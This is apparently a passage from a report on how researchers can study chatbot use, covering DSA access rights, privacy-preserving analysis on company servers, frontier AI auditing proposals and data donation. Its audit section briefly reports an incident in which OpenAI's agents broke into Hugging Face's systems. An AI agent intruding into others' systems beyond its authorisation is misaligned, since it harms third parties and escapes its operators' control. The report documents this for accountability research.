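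Article 40(12) lets researchers use publicly accessible data without going through vetting. This right is valuable on social media, where people post in public. For ChatGPT, it would presumably cover little beyond shared links and the customised chatbots that users publish, since nearly all conversations are private.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as generate answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that an ordinary chat doesn't necessarily involve a search, and that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions.

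In the donated histories that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT searched the web in only 6.1% of turns, though the histories include older conversations from when searching was less common. If the law covered only those turns, researchers would have no right to access the other 94% or so, which probably include most conversations about distress.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the law could still cover the chat function as one of the "related systems" whose risks a company must assess along with those of its service. OpenAI could reply by citing Vermeulen and Lemoine's own example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. Nobody will know which reading prevails until researchers make requests and the regulator rules on them.

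Experience with social media suggests that granted access may take time. The DSA's rules began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023, but the procedure for vetted researchers only started in October 2025. That month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain even public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for the same kind of failure. More encouragingly, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries are drawing readers away from news sites.

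### Running the analysis on the company's servers

Researchers can sometimes analyse logs without receiving them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that makes this possible. The AI company puts its data on a secure server and gives the researchers made-up data with the same structure to write and test their code on. The company then reviews the code and runs it on the real data, and the researchers receive only the result.

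The French video service Dailymotion tried this in 2023. Outside researchers asked whether its recommendation system gave disproportionate exposure to sexually suggestive videos, and found that it didn't. Beers and Toner expect the same arrangement to work for chatbot logs, for example to measure how often a chatbot gives toxic replies.

A later trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute tested a way for each side to keep its material secret from the other. The institute's test questions and a model supplied by Anthropic went into a sealed part of a computer, which produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours. The model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were a public set about biology, so the trial did not test any current product.

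This approach answers the privacy objection to opening the logs, but it doesn't ensure that the company is honest. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could refuse any question. The owner also supplied the data, and the researchers couldn't tell whether anything was missing. OpenMined has proposed ways to stop owners from deleting records before an audit.

Donors could help with that problem by consenting to let researchers check on the server whether particular donated conversations appear in the company's dataset. This could reveal missing conversations, which neither the logs nor the donated files could show alone. If the company had removed 5% of all conversations at random, checking 59 donated ones would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The researchers would first have to set aside conversations that the company had said it would exclude, such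 as deleted ones. The check would work poorly if the company had removed only a rare and sensitive kind of conversation that few donors had.

### Access for professional auditors

Several proposals from 2026 would give auditors much deeper access to AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they use more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider the top two levels feasible yet. Their list of risks includes addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, so such an audit could cover the subjects that interest donation researchers.

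Most of the new American laws and bills concentrate on catastrophic risks and on the models themselves, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They argue that auditors should also see operational logs, complaints and incident records, and that "insufficient evidence" should be an acceptable verdict, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices, but mainly to examine models before release, which would reveal little about how people use the products afterwards.

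Access on a company's premises can be very restrictive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

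Goyal and colleagues also tested how different resources help auditors. Auditors measuring whether a system treated two groups differently benefited more from extra data and computing power than from seeing inside the system, but inside access was more useful for detecting a developer who had reported a false result. None of the experiments involved usage logs, but a similar contrast fits them. Donated conversations can improve an estimate considerably, while proving that a company has misreported its own records may require seeing those records.

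### Which source suits which question

The table compares the three sources and marks in bold where donation is the better one.

| Question | Company usage report | Granted access | Donation | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people use the product? | Counts accounts | Could verify the count | Cannot tell | Developer logs |
| What share of use concerns each topic? | Very large sample, fixed categories | Under the DSA, only for research on systemic risks | Rough check of the shares | Company report for size, **donation** for checking the labels |
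| How common is a rare harm? | Large sample, but error rates often missing | Enough cases to measure errors | Usually too few cases | Granted access for the rate, **donation** for detailed cases |
| What did the company do about flagged users? | What the company chooses to publish | Flags, staff reviews and suspensions | Only what the user saw | Granted access |
| How do people divide their use between rival products? | One company's products | One company at a time | Histories from several services | **Donation** |
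| How does use relate to health or work? | Small surveys or broad job categories | Logs that lack this information | Surveys and work records, with consent | **Donation** |

OpenAI expects its count of users to exceed the number of individuals, because one person may have two accounts and a logged-out user who switches devices is counted as two people. A national survey could estimate the size of the overcount, but a donation study can't, because it has no data on people outside its sample.

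Donation has the clearest advantage when people use rival products. OpenAI can't see whether someone who stopped asking ChatGPT for medical advice now asks Claude, and a regulator would have to combine private records from both companies to find out. A donor can provide both histories. Researchers can then sort them by the same topics, as Yan and colleagues did when they sorted publicly shared conversations from five chatbots into seven topics.

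Donation is also better for linking AI use to people's lives, even though developers have more data. OpenAI's usage paper matched about 130,000 users to job and education categories taken from public sources. An outside firm held this information, and the researchers could see results only for groups of at least 100 people. These results showed that people in well-paid professions used ChatGPT more for work, but not whether a particular nurse used it during night shifts, found the answers useful or slept worse afterwards, which a linked record could show.
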